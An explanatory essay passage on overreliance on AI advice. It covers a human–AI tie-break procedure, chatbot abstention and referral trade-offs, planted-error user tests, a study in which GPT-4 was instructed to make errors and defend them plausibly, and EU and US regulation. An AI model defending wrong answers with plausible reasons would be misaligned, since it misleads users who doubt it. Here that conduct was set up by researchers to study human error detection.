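People who have already decided may be too reluctant to change their minds. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found that people who disagreed with a correct AI adopted its answer only 34% of the time. The paper proposes no longer leaving them to decide whether to switch. Instead, one person and the AI judge the case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

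Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure with more than 41,000 human judgements from ten existing datasets, covering subjects such as skin cancers, colonoscopies and faked videos. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It requires a second person's time in 22–49% of cases.

However, the procedure is worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Compared with letting people see the AI's advice and make the final decision themselves, it lowered accuracy by about 12 points when the AI was wrong and raised it by about 10 points when the AI was right. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, the procedure led to roughly 80 more right decisions per 1,000 cases where the AI was right and 27 fewer where it was wrong. A hospital might still reject the procedure if the 27 were missed cancers and the 80 were mostly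 false alarms avoided.

It also depends on people who can do the task. For a yes-or-no question, suppose that each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and that their mistakes are independent. The procedure is then right with probability:

h × a + h² × (1 − a) + (1 − h) × a × h

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements in which the second person sides with whichever of them is right. Rearranging the formula shows that the procedure beats the AI alone only when:

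(h ÷ (1 − h))² > a ÷ (1 − a)

If the AI is right 77% of the time, each person has to be right more than about 65% of the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, that threshold rises to about 81%. Two doctors may well be that accurate, but two relatives looking at a rash probably aren't, and would do better to follow the AI or see a doctor.

### Asking, declining and handing over

Developers can also change the advice itself so that less depends on the user, for example by having the chatbot ask for missing facts. In Google's Fitbit study, this made the chatbot's diagnoses more accurate. Questions take time, which could matter in an emergency, so a chatbot should probably ask first about signs that call for an ambulance. For a headache, these include a sudden onset, the detail that one participant in the Oxford trial left out.

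A chatbot can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, for example when two of its attempts at a question disagree. When Kalai and colleagues tested this rule, Gemini 3 Pro withheld about one right answer for every two wrong ones. That is a good trade for trivia or a question like the weight limit of a lift, but a worse one for a patient who has nobody else to ask, because giving no advice did worse than any model in the NOHARM benchmark.

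Referring users to a professional gives them a next step, but it can cause many false alarms. In an invented example, 10,000 people ask a chatbot about a symptom, and 100 of them need emergency care. The chatbot tells five of those 100 to wait and sends 990 of the other 9,900 to hospital needlessly. After its developer makes it more cautious, it misses only two emergencies but sends 2,970 people to hospital needlessly.

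| | Emergencies missed | Needless hospital visits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original version | 5 | 990 |
| More cautious version | 2 | 2,970 |

Each extra emergency caught leads to 660 needless visits. This may be worthwhile for a suspected heart attack, but those visits lengthen the wait for everyone else, including people with real emergencies. Chatbots already tend to be cautious, judging by the ChatGPT Health and psychiatric triage tests. A nurse on the telephone can settle many false alarms more cheaply than a hospital, though telephone lines can fill up too, as they did at the French poison centres.

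Referring users to an official source has the least downside when that source has the exact answer. If a user asks about Sully Island, a chatbot could give the published time of low water, explain how long the causeway stays open before and after it, and show the line of the tide table it used. Users can compare two times far more easily than they can work out a tide, so this would meet Vasconcelos and colleagues' condition. A bare link to the table would help less, because many people can't read a tide table well enough.

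### Testing with real users before release

It is hard to predict which of these changes will help, so Kim and colleagues recommend testing such features with users before deployment. The Oxford trial showed that simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones.

Such a test could measure the detection rate directly by planting known errors. If a chatbot is wrong 1% of the time, researchers would need about 30,000 ordinary answers to see how people respond to 300 errors. With one planted error per person, they would need only 300 participants to estimate the detection rate to within about six percentage points. They would have to use imagined problems, because giving dangerous advice to people who are really ill would be unethical. They would also need to surround each planted error with plenty of good answers, because people who meet a mistake in every second reply may become much more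 watchful than they would be at home.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in people's on-screen behaviour. They asked 77 people from two universities to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen with help from GPT-4. The researchers had told the model to give a wrong ranking and to make 11 errors about the article and 20 about the trip. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and copying.

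Five patterns distinguished people who kept many of the errors from those who kept few:

| Behaviour | People who kept many errors | People who kept few errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying (trip) | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Starting the task (article and trip) | No such reading phase | Read the task before turning to the LLM |
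| Consulting the LLM (ranking) | Went back to it for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items themselves |
| Editing (article) | Scrolled around and pasted long passages near the end | Changed particular words and sentences |
| Hesitating (ranking) | Paused, questioned the LLM, then accepted its answer | No matching pattern |

The last pattern shows a risk of asking the same chatbot again. These users had doubts and acted on them, but the model had instructions to defend its errors with plausible reasons. A real chatbot may change its answer more easily, though it may also do so when its first answer was right.

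Liu and colleagues hope that software could use these signs to interrupt only when someone seems to be relying too much on the AI, but they have not yet tested such a system. The patterns are correlations, and the researchers based their interpretation partly on what participants said about their strategies. The signs would also be hard to detect in many safety-critical conversations, such as when someone asks whether chest pain can wait until Monday and reads the reply without pasting or editing anything.

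### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. High-risk systems include those that triage emergency patients and many that form part of medical devices. The Act originally set these requirements to apply from August 2026 for listed uses such as triage, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

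Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on the purpose its provider intends, so a general-purpose chatbot does not become high-risk just because people ask it about chest pain. Article 14 also assumes that somebody has the job of overseeing the system, but nobody has that job when a person uses a chatbot alone at home. Chatbots do fall under Article 50, which Blanchard and colleagues describe as a transparency rule. It requires that users know they are dealing with AI, but this doesn't help them decide whether a particular answer is right.

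American law treats software for clinicians and software for patients differently. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely primarily on those recommendations. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance to relax its approach to some clinician software that gives only one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The exemption rests on the assumption that clinicians who can review the reasoning will do so, but radiologists and AI-trained physicians still often missed errors in the experiments.

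Software that gives such recommendations to patients does not qualify for this exemption, so the FDA can regulate it as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA usually does not regulate general-purpose chatbots this way because their developers do not market them for those purposes, even if people often use them that way.

Even when a regulator can act, the remedy may be another warning. American investigators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot apparently played a role. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and sent them software with more prominent alerts and extra checks. Kahn and colleagues report that drivers did not have to read the summary of the changes and could ignore some of the new safety features. The regulator opened another investigation four months after the recall.
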